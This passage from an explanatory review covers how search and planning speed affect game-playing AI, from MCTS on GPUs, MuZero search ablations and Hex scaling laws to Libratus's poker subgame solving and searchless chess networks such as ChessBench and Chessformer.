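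Moving data also slows planning. In many programs, an ordinary processor maintains the tree while a graphics chip (GPU) runs the network, so positions and results must be passed between them. Programmers can avoid much of this transfer by putting the game and the tree on the GPU as well. Muppidi and colleagues built their planner with JAX, a library for such programs, and took their games from collections written for it. Programs that run this way are less flexible, because they usually set aside memory for the whole tree in advance and run the same number of simulations for every game in a batch, even when some decisions are easy.

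### Merging positions and guessing moves

A search can also save time by avoiding repeated work. In chess, different move orders often lead to the same position, which an ordinary tree search stores and evaluates once for each route. *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2021) merges these copies, turning the tree into a graph. The paper identifies network evaluation as the bottleneck of AlphaZero's search, and merging reduces the number of evaluations. Merging also cut memory use by 30% to 70%, depending on the position.

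Merging positions reached by different routes can leave a move's recorded value out of date. Suppose a move has averaged 0.1 over four visits, but simulations along another route have since raised the value of the resulting position to 0.2. The next time the search tries the move, it sends back 0.6 without running the network, which brings the move's average to (4 × 0.1 + 0.6)/5 = 0.2. Czech and colleagues make this correction whenever the two values differ by more than 0.01, and they limit the value sent back to the range of possible results.

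At five seconds per move, the graph alone added about 110 Elo in crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. With four further changes to the search, the gain was about 310 Elo. In ordinary chess, the graph and the other changes together added only about 69 Elo. Merging also ignores how a position was reached, which can matter because some rules depend on earlier moves, as do the outputs of networks that take recent moves as input. Czech and colleagues saw no major problem from this in chess. For Go, Cheng and colleagues let two identical positions share a stored network result only if their histories match.

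Cheng and colleagues propose *speculative search* to reduce the waiting between moves when a program plays against itself. Normally, the program finishes searching one move before it starts on the next. With speculative search, it takes the leading move halfway through the search as a prediction of the final choice, and starts searching the next position while the first search continues. If the prediction is right, the second search is already half done when the first one finishes. If it is wrong, the program discards the early work and restarts the second search.

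The gain depends on how often the guess is right. In KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, the best move after 800 simulations was still the best after 1,600 in 83.8% of cases. With a search split into $n$ stages and a probability $p$ that the guesses succeed, the expected time per move is

$$\frac{p}{n} + (1-p)$$

of the original. For two stages and $p = 0.838$, this comes to 0.58, a speed-up of 1.72. The discarded work adds about 8% to the computation. More stages allow the program to look more moves ahead, but its guesses then rest on fewer simulations and fail more often.

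The headline result is a 5.81-fold speed-up in generating training games on one GPU. It comes from 9×9 Go with a small network, five moves of look-ahead and a cache that stores network results for reuse. Part of the speed-up must come from the cache, which the program can use without speculation. In tests on a related game, NoGo, the cache already handled 51% of requests with no look-ahead, and 57% with five moves of look-ahead. Cheng and colleagues also highlight a speed-up of 2.37 without a cache, in 9×9 Go with a larger network and four moves of look-ahead.

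In a complete training comparison on the full 19×19 board, the program with speculation used one move of look-ahead and reached a rating of 7,000 Elo 1.91 times as fast as KataGo. KataGo's training time is an extrapolation because the settings differed, but the same program without speculation kept pace with KataGo, which makes the comparison more credible. The 1.91 figure is probably the better guide to what speculation offers a large project. Both results are savings in training time, not in the finished player's search time.

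### When the world does not wait

In most board-game research, the game stops while the program searches, but in a video game the situation keeps changing. Researchers describe this trade-off using the *value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss from the time spent on it. Suppose 32 more simulations raise the chance of finding a move worth 100 points from 80% to 85%. They add 5 points on average, so the program should run them only if the delay loses fewer than 5 points.

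Muppidi and colleagues trained programs to make this judgement. In their versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the game advances at a fixed rate, and the program can search for one to four frames, running 32 simulations per frame. During the search, the policy network makes quick moves. The search takes those moves into account, so it plans for the situation in which its action will take effect. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board stays unchanged during the search, but each simulation uses one unit of the player's clock. When the clock runs out, the policy network plays the rest of the game without search.

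A second, small network called the gate sets how long the planner searches. Its inputs are the current state of the game, the planner's value estimate, some of the planner's internal features and, in the clock games, the remaining time. The researchers first trained an AlphaZero-style planner for each game and froze it, then trained the gate by trial and error on the game's own rewards. They didn't need to add a penalty for thinking, because a badly timed search already lowers the score. Running the gate once takes a tiny fraction of the time a search takes.

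| Game | Measure | Best fixed budget | Result with that budget | Result with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pac-Man | Game score | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | Game score | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | Game score | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | Expected score per game | 128 simulations | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | Expected score per game | 64 simulations | 0.51 | 0.59 |

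In the first three games, every budget allows 32 simulations per frame, so the gate's advantage comes from timing. Four frames was never the best fixed budget, although it allowed the most thorough searches. In Tetris, the best fixed budget was three frames, but the gate never chose it. The gate reacted at once on nearly empty boards and mostly searched for two or four frames on crowded ones.

The effect of danger on search time depended on the game. In Pac-Man, the gate reacted quickly when a ghost was close and searched longest when the ghosts were far away. In Snake, it searched longer when the snake had few safe ways to continue. Both patterns make sense, because a nearby ghost leaves no time for a long search, while a snake in a tight space needs to choose its route carefully. In Hex and Go, the gate mostly chose the smallest search when there was little time left on the clock.

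The programs also worked when the game and the planner ran separately on two GPUs. At nine frames per second, a four-frame search has 444 milliseconds to run its 128 simulations. At that rate, scores on all three types of GPU tested stayed close to those in simulation. The slowest type missed many deadlines only at the highest frame rates.

Planning speed has the clearest value in this setting, since a faster planner could run the same search with less delay. But in their preprint, Muppidi and colleagues got gains of 10% to 65% in the three video games without a faster planner. Their search also used a perfect simulator of the game, which most real-time systems don't have. The results depended heavily on which trained planner they started from.

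### The worst case

Some planning problems are out of reach at any realistic speed, even with a perfect world model. When a problem consists of true-or-false facts and actions that change them, deciding whether a plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable amount of time. One difficulty is that $n$ facts allow up to $2^n$ states, and even the shortest plan can be very long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 1,023 moves with 10 discs and over a million with 20.

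A planner can avoid listing all the states. In *sparse sampling*, a method by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, it tries each action a fixed number of times in a simulator, then does the same from every state it reaches, down to a chosen depth. With $A$ actions, $C$ samples of each and a depth of $H$, the work grows as

$$(A\,C)^H$$

The number of states in the world doesn't appear in this formula, so the method takes the same amount of computation in a world with a thousand states as in one with a trillion. But the depth is still in the exponent, so with three actions and five samples of each, every further step multiplies the work by 15. Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that for any planner that can only sample from a simulator, the work grows exponentially with depth in the worst case.

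These results cover every problem of a given kind, including those with no helpful pattern. The Tower of Hanoi does have a helpful pattern, and a person who knows the rule for the next move can solve the puzzle without search. Practical planners depend on finding such patterns, so the theory is better evidence for the importance of knowledge than of speed.

### How far ahead people plan

People also look further ahead as they gain expertise, at least in some games. Kuperwajs and colleagues discuss a two-player game where the goal is to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. It has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ undecided positions, too many for anyone to examine. Researchers fitted a search program to people's moves and found robust evidence that stronger players plan more deeply. Stronger players also overlook fewer important patterns on the board. The researchers inferred planning depth from the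 fitted program because nobody can observe a player's search directly.

The evidence is divided on whether stronger chess players search differently from weaker ones. In 1946, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference in their search, but the stronger players were better at reconstructing positions from memory. Some later studies have found differences in search, and time pressure or counting backwards harms experts' play more than novices'. One proposal is that search explains the progress from novice to expert, and pattern recognition explains the progress from expert to grandmaster.

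None of this shows that experts think faster. A player can search deeper at the same speed by dropping bad moves sooner, or by thinking longer when it matters. There is some evidence for the latter. In a study of 12.5 million online chess games, players seemed to spend more time on positions where planning would help more, and stronger players did this more. Muppidi and colleagues' gate learned to make similar choices.

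Human thinking is evidence against the strong claim that general intelligence requires fast planning. People can deal with a wide variety of problems while imagining perhaps one state per second, or 25 at most. But counting states may understate how fast people plan. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, people break problems into parts and can group many small actions into one imagined step. Someone comparing two jobs can imagine a whole year in each without imagining each day.

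People get by with small searches because they already know a lot about what is worth considering. A system that knows less might need to examine many more possible futures to decide equally well, so the human case is weaker evidence that faster planning wouldn't help today's AI.

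## How much extra search improves play and learning

Faster planning lets a system run a larger search in the same time, so its value depends on how much a larger search improves the result. *Learning to Play* puts the contribution of search to AlphaGo Zero's strength at Go at around 2,000 Elo points, compared with the same network playing without search. Taken at face value, that gap means the network alone would score about one point in 100,000 games against the full system.

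The 2,000-point figure covers only the search during play, though. AlphaGo Zero also searched throughout its training, both to compute its training targets and to choose moves in the games it learned from. A network trained without that search would have been even weaker, but the figure doesn't show by how much.

### Removing search from MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses of search in MuZero, which learns its own model, and tested it on eight tasks. Ms. Pacman and Hero are Atari games, and Minipacman is a small version of Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes. Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid are physics simulations in which the program must balance a double pendulum, make an animal run and make a human figure stand. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In the eighth task, MuZero played Go on a 9×9 board against a program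 of strong amateur level. The full MuZero ran 10 simulations per decision in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other five tasks.

The most reduced version looked only one step ahead when computing training targets and chose actions directly from the policy network. Its median score was 46.7 on a scale where an untrained network gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100. The researchers then restored search for the training targets, for choosing actions during training, or for both. None of the versions in the table used search during testing.

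| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training actions only | Search for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

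Search during training raised the median from 46.7 to 90.3, and search at test time added the last 9.7 points, so roughly four fifths of the benefit came through training. A faster planner would mostly shorten training or produce a better network, and the finished system could often run without the planner.

Removing search at test time hurt MuZero most in Acrobot and Go. It kept only a third of its score in Acrobot, and its win rate in Go fell from 72% to 40%. In the other six tasks, it lost at most about 12 points.

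Search helps training in two ways. It provides better targets, which train the network to recognize the right action in a position, and it chooses better actions, which lead to positions worth learning from. MuZero needed the targets in Sokoban, where it scored nothing when it used search only to choose actions. But in Hero and Minipacman, using search only to choose actions worked better than the full MuZero.

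### Deeper and larger searches

The same researchers also tested whether search has to be deep to help. They limited the depth of the tree during training, kept the number of simulations the same, and then measured the network's performance without search. Trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in those two tasks and in Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but hurt performance in Minipacman. The number of simulations mattered more than the depth. Training with very few simulations generally hurt performance, but in many tasks so did training with too many.

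In every task except Go, they also gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per decision, which is 12.5 times the usual budget for most tasks. The median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual budget, although Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly. One likely cause is that errors in the learned model add up over a sequence of imagined steps. But when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, larger searches raised the median by only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, which probably overstates the gain, because search with the simulator also has access to hidden information, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

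The worst results came from *breadth-first search*, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. The version in these tests ignored the policy network and picked the action with the highest value. Scores collapsed with any amount of this search, even with the real simulator. After five simulations in Sokoban, enough to try each of the five actions once, the agent played much worse than if it had followed the policy network without searching.

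Hamrick and colleagues blame the value network. It was trained on positions reached by sensible play, so it makes larger errors about positions that follow an odd move. A search that tries every move and takes the highest estimate tends to choose moves that the network overestimates, as minimax does. MCTS mostly avoids these errors because the policy network steers it away from odd moves. The result is awkward for the claim about planning speed, since the agent made worse decisions after examining more futures.

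Search did little to help agents in unfamiliar situations either. The researchers trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. Search helped more with the real simulator, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores still levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the test mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

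These eight tasks may be too easy. Hamrick and colleagues themselves suspect that many popular test environments don't require sophisticated reasoning. In tests by Schrittwieser and colleagues, longer searches improved play much more in Go than in Ms. Pacman. If the problems on the way to general AI are more like Go than Ms. Pacman, the median over the eight tasks understates the value of search at decision time.

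### Trading training for search in Hex

The MuZero study shows where search helps, but not how much compute a given improvement takes. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, a game where two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex suits this kind of study because its difficulty rises steadily with board size, and because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method, ranging in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other.

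Between random play and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. A program trained with twice as much computation as its opponent therefore won about two thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

All these programs examined 64 positions per move. Jones then varied the search of trained programs on the 9×9 board from 1 position per move to 512, and compared them at equal strength. With ten times as much training, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, one that needed 60 positions per move would need only 4. This trade-off ends when the search is down to a single position, which takes little more than two tenfold increases in training even when starting from 512.

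Together, the two results imply that a tenfold larger search adds about 500/log₁₀ 15 = 425 Elo points. Since 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in playing strength, the elasticity of strength is 500/400 = 1.25 for training and 425/400 = 1.06 for search. By this measure, training is narrowly the bottleneck. The calculation applies to the middle of the range, because a network gains little from more search once it is close to perfect play.

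Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training. He thinks the two came out nearly equal because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position that might come up.

### When longer training pays off

A developer pays for training once and for search on every move. Suppose training has cost $C$ and each move costs $t$. Training ten times as long costs another $9C$ and lowers the cost of a move to $t/15$. After $n$ moves, the developer has recovered the expense if

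$$n\left(t - \frac{t}{15}\right) > 9C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n > \frac{9 \times 15}{14}\cdot\frac{C}{t} \approx 9.6\,\frac{C}{t}$$

The same exchange rate gives the break-even point for smaller and larger increases.

| Training multiplied by | Extra training cost | New cost per move | Pays off after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $C$ | $t/2.3$ | $1.8\,C/t$ moves |
| 10 | $9C$ | $t/15$ | $9.6\,C/t$ moves |
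| 100 | $99C$ | $t/225$ | $99\,C/t$ moves |

These numbers are large in practice. In AlphaZero's method, almost all the computation in training is search during the program's games against itself. If the finished program searches as much per move as it did in training, $C/t$ is roughly the number of moves it played in training. Jones's longest runs on the 9×9 board had a limit of 2 billion positions. For a program trained that long, ten times more training would reduce total computation only after about 19 billion moves of play.

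Extra compute should go to search when a program will make few decisions and to training when it will make many. A team preparing for one championship match should use more search, while a company whose program answers millions of players a day should train longer. Deadlines can override this, because a program that has to answer within a few milliseconds doesn't have time to make up for weak training by searching longer.

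Faster planning shortens training by nearly the same factor as it shortens a move, because training consists mostly of search. The ratio $C/t$ therefore hardly changes, and both routes to a stronger program, more training and more search per move, take less time.

### Other games, other slopes

Hex may not be typical. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after every move. Strength again rose smoothly with training computation, but much more slowly. They found an elasticity of 0.55 in both games, compared with the roughly 1.3 they calculated from Jones's Hex data. At 0.55, ten times the training computation adds 220 Elo points instead of 500, and a program trained with twice its opponent's computation can expect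 to score only 59%.

The results for the two games agree even though a player has at most 7 moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros can't explain why the results for Hex differ. They suggest the cause could be the games themselves or the networks, since Jones made his larger networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made theirs wider.

If the return on training differs this much between games, the 15-to-10 exchange rate and the break-even points above probably differ too. If a tenfold larger search were also worth 425 Elo points in Connect Four, search would be the bottleneck there by a wide margin. We can't tell from these experiments whether search is the bottleneck, because the programs all ran the same number of simulations per move.

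More training computation can also fail to improve play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that larger networks played Checkers and the board game Oware better up to a certain size, then got worse beyond it. They had not reached perfect play, since networks trained on Oware with other settings reached higher ratings. The paper's explanation is that many different games end in the same few positions, so those positions appear unusually often in the self-play training data. The larger networks judged these late positions more accurately and early ones less accurately, although the early ones matter more for winning. Adding search would not obviously fix that, but a better mix of training positions might.

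### Splitting a fixed amount of time

When training time is limited, a program that searches longer before each action makes better decisions and gets better training targets, but fewer of them. *Think Neither Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (Moerland, Deichler and colleagues) measured this trade-off on three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, rocking a car up a hill and driving a car to a ball. The program had a perfect model, and the total time was fixed at between 500 seconds and 270 minutes, depending on the task.

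The best number of simulations per action was 8 for the pole and 32 for each of the cars, and using fewer or more gave worse results. In the driving task, the program completed 750 attempts with 16 simulations per action, 332 with 32, and 93 with 128. With 128, its learning followed much the same course as with 32, but it had made less progress when time ran out. With 16, it settled early on a mediocre way of driving, probably because the targets from such short searches were unreliable. The researchers repeated each setting only three times, so the exact best numbers are uncertain.

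Faster planning helps most directly by easing the tradeoff between producing more targets and producing better ones. If search takes up most of the time and each simulation takes half as long, the program can run twice as many simulations per attempt without making fewer attempts, until something else becomes the limit.

However, an intermediate budget can be best even when time isn't the constraint. Hamrick and colleagues fixed the number of learning steps instead of the time, and too many simulations still did harm in many tasks. Making better use of each simulation can also replace speed, as Gumbel MuZero did in Go with very few simulations.

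### What search adds as the network learns

If training copies the results of search into the network, search may matter less as training continues. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that the copying works as intended. It tested whether AlphaZero acted on concepts in Hex and whether those concepts could be read from the network's internal activity. The search found concepts before the network learned to encode them.

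The network alone doesn't always catch up with the network using search, though. In Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues found a consistent gap between play with search and play without it throughout training. A better network also makes the search better, which raises the level the network has to reach. In a game as small as 9×9 Hex, this improvement eventually stops at perfect play, but no program is known to be near that limit in full-size Go.

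Even a shallow search can beat a weak network. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tested networks that play without search and whose weights were constructed directly instead of learned. The Connect Four network won more than 99% of its games against random moves but lost all 800 games against a program that searched four moves ahead, which is a weak opponent by the standards of a solved game. The searching programs also used their own hand-set evaluations, so search depth was not the only difference.

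A program can also win games despite planning badly. *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* reports that in four-in-a-row, a game researchers use to study how people plan, the program played whole games well but failed 93% of puzzles. A program that wins its games may rarely meet the kind of position in which its search goes wrong. Improving the program's evaluation with a value function modelled on human thinking raised its accuracy on the puzzles by 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, it still failed more than three quarters of them.

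### Poker, where search turned defeat into victory

The strongest case for search during play comes from poker. In 2015, Claudico, a program from a Carnegie Mellon University team, played 80,000 hands against four top professionals. It lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Brown (2026) in *RL for LLMs*. (A big blind is a forced bet used as the unit of stakes.) Noam Brown, now at OpenAI, then built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm. In a 120,000-hand match in January 2017, Libratus beat four professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*.

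The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, which has 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve in advance. Libratus therefore began with a *blueprint*, a strategy for a simplified version of the game. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the blueprint was detailed for the early rounds and only approximate for the later ones. When a hand reached a later round, the program built a more detailed version of the rest of the hand and solved it during play.

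AlphaZero's kind of search would not work here, because the players can't see each other's cards. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows why with a coin toss that only player 1 sees. She can sell, which earns her $0.50 on heads and loses her $0.50 on tails, or she can play, in which case player 2 guesses how the coin landed. If she plays, she loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

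If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 sells on heads and plays on tails, and earns $0.75 on average. Player 2's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time. Player 1 then earns an average of $0.75 − $0.25 = $0.50 by playing on heads and loses $0.50 by playing on tails, the same as selling, so her overall average is zero. But if selling paid off on tails instead of heads, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time. Player 2's best strategy therefore depends on the value of selling, even though player 1 has already turned that option down when player 2 guesses.

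A planner that looks only at the current situation gets this wrong. Suppose player 1 has been playing on 75% of heads and 50% of tails. When she plays, the coin is heads 60% of the time, so the planner always guesses heads. She can then exploit it by playing only on tails. Brown and Sandholm's method accounts for what the opponent could have earned elsewhere. In theory, this guarantees that the new strategy is no more *exploitable* than the blueprint, meaning it loses no more to a perfect opponent. Solving again as the hand went on made the strategy far less exploitable.

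Brown and Sandholm call these techniques a key component of Libratus. The two match results alone can't show how much the techniques contributed, because the programs were two years apart and the conditions differed.

People often quote a multiplier for the value of such search. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, published with a 2025 interview with Brown, equates one unit of computation at decision time with a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. This is more a loose claim than a measurement, because it is the hosts' summary and specifies neither a game nor an amount of search.

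The Hex results show that any such number depends heavily on how compute is counted. In percentage terms, search has no advantage, because replacing a thousandfold increase in training would take 15³ = 3,375 times as much search. For a single move, however, search takes far less compute than training. If training took 2 billion searches, ten times as much training would take another 18 billion, while the same gain on one move would take 14 extra searches. Over billions of moves, that advantage disappears.

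### How far games carry over

Go, Hex and poker suit search unusually well. Their rules provide an exact model that takes very little compute to run, the final result is unambiguous, and a single imprecise move can lose the game. A household robot or a business strategist has neither such a model nor an unambiguous result, so results from board games probably overstate how much larger searches would help them. Results from the easy tasks in the MuZero study may understate it.

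The methods have not transferred easily between domains either. Brown told Imbue, an AI company, that the ways of using extra computation in poker and Go were "always relatively domain specific". He expected huge gains if somebody found a general way to do it. He said on the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, recorded after language models had begun to reason at length, that even a budget of $10 million would not have got much out of GPT-3. A system may have to be fairly capable already before more computation per decision helps much.

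## Networks trained to answer without searching

In *amortized planning*, a form of background planning, a program searches many positions and trains a network on the results until the network can give similar answers without searching. This spreads the computation used in past searches over all the network's later decisions, much as a company amortizes the price of a machine over years of use. AlphaZero's policy network learns this way from visit counts, which record how often the search tried each move. If such networks could match the searches they learned from, a finished system would gain little from faster planning.

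### What the network learns from a search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well networks can play chess without searching. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. The resulting public dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion action values. Running these evaluations one after another would take about 8,864 days, or 24 years.

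Each action value is an estimated chance of winning. Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula converts a score of $c$ into a percentage:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn gives a win percentage of 59%, and three pawns gives 75%. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and the largest version has 270 million parameters. It takes a position and a move as input and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of win percentage between 0% and 100%. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, without examining the opponent's replies. It then plays the move with the highest average win percentage.

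Ruoss and colleagues also used a smaller network to compare action values with two other training targets. The network solved 83.3% of test puzzles when it learned action values, 77.5% when it learned a single value for each position, and 65.7% when it learned only Stockfish's best move. Much of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, because a position with 30 legal moves provides 30 action values but only one best move. A network trained only on the best move therefore loses most of the information a search produces.

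The network chooses a move without searching, which saves the roughly 1.5 seconds Stockfish spent on each position. But it would have to choose over 500 million moves to avoid as much searching as Stockfish did for the dataset, even ignoring the computation used to train the network. A network also isn't necessarily faster than a search. Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractical in terms of speed and expect them to do poorly in computer tournaments that limit computation.

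### How much strength the search added in 2024

In a tournament between programs, the largest network reached 2299 Elo. Its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move, reached 2711. The 412-point difference corresponds to an expected score of about 8.5% for the network against its teacher.

The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each in three versions. The first played the move its policy network rated highest. The second tried every legal move and used the value network to compare the resulting positions, which amounts to a search one move deep. The third ran 400 simulations.

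| Program | Policy network only | Value network, one move ahead | 400 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's rating and 566 to Leela's, compared with using the policy network alone. Without search, Leela's policy network would score less than 4% against the full program. Looking one move ahead made up between a fifth and a third of the rating difference.

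Stockfish also played with 1.5 seconds per position, roughly the time it needs to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move. It reached a rating of 2935 when it could divide that time freely, compared with 2711 when it gave every move 50 milliseconds. The 224-point gain came from spending the same time on better-chosen moves, so it reflects more efficient planning rather than faster planning.

The ChessBench network earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that humans tend to resign lost games while bots play on. People often describe the network as playing at grandmaster level because of its rating against humans, but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer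 "master" because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings at equal strength.

The network can fail to finish a won game, which helps a bot that plays on instead of resigning. The dataset gives every forced mate a value of 100%, whether it takes three moves or ten, so the network isn't trained to prefer the quicker one. It can start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and never deliver mate. A program that searches would find which line ends in mate sooner. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked certain to win, so the playing program was not entirely free of search.

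### The 2026 networks

Newer networks are stronger and need much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games Leela played against itself while searching about 600 positions per move. The network learned to predict the search's visit counts and the result of the game. Its design suits chess better than the ChessBench network's. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit, and the position on the board affects how strongly the squares influence one another. With this feature, a small test network gained 83 Elo on the same training data.

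Monroe and colleagues repeated the tournament without any searching programs and again fixed the ChessBench network's rating at 2299. Chessformer's policy reached 2374, plus or minus 37 points. It runs once per move, using about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 427 billion for the ChessBench network. When Chessformer instead compared the positions after each legal move, it reached 2466.

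The shared rating of 2299 makes it possible to estimate how much of the gap remains, though comparisons across tournaments are rough.

| Player without deeper search | Elo | Gap to Stockfish as teacher (2711) | Gap to Leela with 400 simulations (2858) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leela policy, 2024 | 2292 | 419 | 566 |
| ChessBench network, 2024 | 2299 | 412 | 559 |
| Leela value, 2024 | 2418 | 293 | 440 |
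| Chessformer policy, 2026 | 2374 | 337 | 484 |
| Chessformer value, 2026 | 2466 | 245 | 392 |

By this estimate, two years of progress closed 82 of the 566 points for networks that run once per move, and 48 of the 440 for those that look one move ahead. Even these figures probably overstate the progress, because they compare a 2026 network with a 2024 search, and search also improves with a better network. The full Leela program gained 105 to 112 Elo when Monroe and colleagues used Chessformer in place of an older network of similar size. Leela has since used Chessformer networks to win three Top Chess Engine Championship events in which Stockfish also competed.

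### Self-play without search

Chessformer learned from players that search, but it plays without searching. Miłosz and colleagues see two problems with this. The visit counts it imitates are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that won't search afterwards. And the positions that strong searching players reached in the training games differ from those the network reaches on its own.

They therefore let the released network play against itself without search, in 1,024 games at a time, and trained it on the outcome of its own moves. Let $v(s)$ be the score that the player to move can expect in position $s$, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The move to the next position $s'$ then has an advantage of

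$$A = \bigl(1 - v(s')\bigr) - v(s)$$

If a player's expected score is 0.50 before a move and the opponent's is 0.40 after it, the player's new expected score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The move's advantage is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, which is positive, so training makes the move more likely.

Training can keep strengthening the moves that already look best until the network stops trying others. Without a safeguard, the network put 99.9% of its probability on one four-move opening sequence. To prevent this, Miłosz and colleagues penalized the network for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising.

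After 2,000 training steps, the researchers' best version was 16.6 Elo (±8.3) stronger than the original network and scored 52% against it in 1,000 games. The researchers caution that they picked this version from many, so part of the gain is probably luck. The gain closes only a few percent of the estimated gap to Leela with 400 simulations. The experiment also started from a network that had learned from searches, so it doesn't show what self-play without search could achieve from scratch.

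The self-play training mostly promoted moves that the network had already ranked second. When the original network chose the wrong move, it had ranked the right one second 71% of the time, and training corrected 29% of those cases. Training corrected none of the 390 positions where the network had given the right move a probability below 5%. A move that the network hardly ever plays can't earn a reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. A search can still find such a move if it runs enough simulations to try it and evaluate the positions that follow.

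When the researchers in the same study trained the original network directly on puzzle solutions, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it became 258 Elo weaker in games. Puzzle accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge how well these networks play. The ChessBench network solved 95.4% of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, but AlphaZero's tournament rating was 171 points higher.

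### Testing whether a network looks ahead

A network that never runs a search could still do something similar internally. Jenner and colleagues used three tests to look for this in Leela's policy network in 2024. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the tests and repeats them on other positions. All three rely on *activations*, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. Leela's network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each square, so researchers can check what it computes about a square that no piece will reach for several moves.

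Suppose a player wins by moving a knight to g3, where the opponent captures it, and then moving the queen to h6. Counting both sides' moves, the queen move is the third. The first test, *activation patching*, checks whether the network uses information about h6 when it decides on the knight move:

1. The researchers run the network on the position and note the probability of the knight move.
2. They change the board slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the winning line no longer works. They run the network again and save its activations.
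3. They return to the original board and run the network a third time, but replace the activations for h6 in one layer with the saved ones.
4. They measure how much the probability of the knight move falls.

They express the fall in *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which makes changes in small and large probabilities comparable. For example, a drop from 5.8% to 1.0% is a fall of 1.8. Patching most squares has little effect, but in the middle layers, patching the third move's square has a large effect, even though nothing needs to happen there yet. In later layers, the effect shifts to the first move's square.

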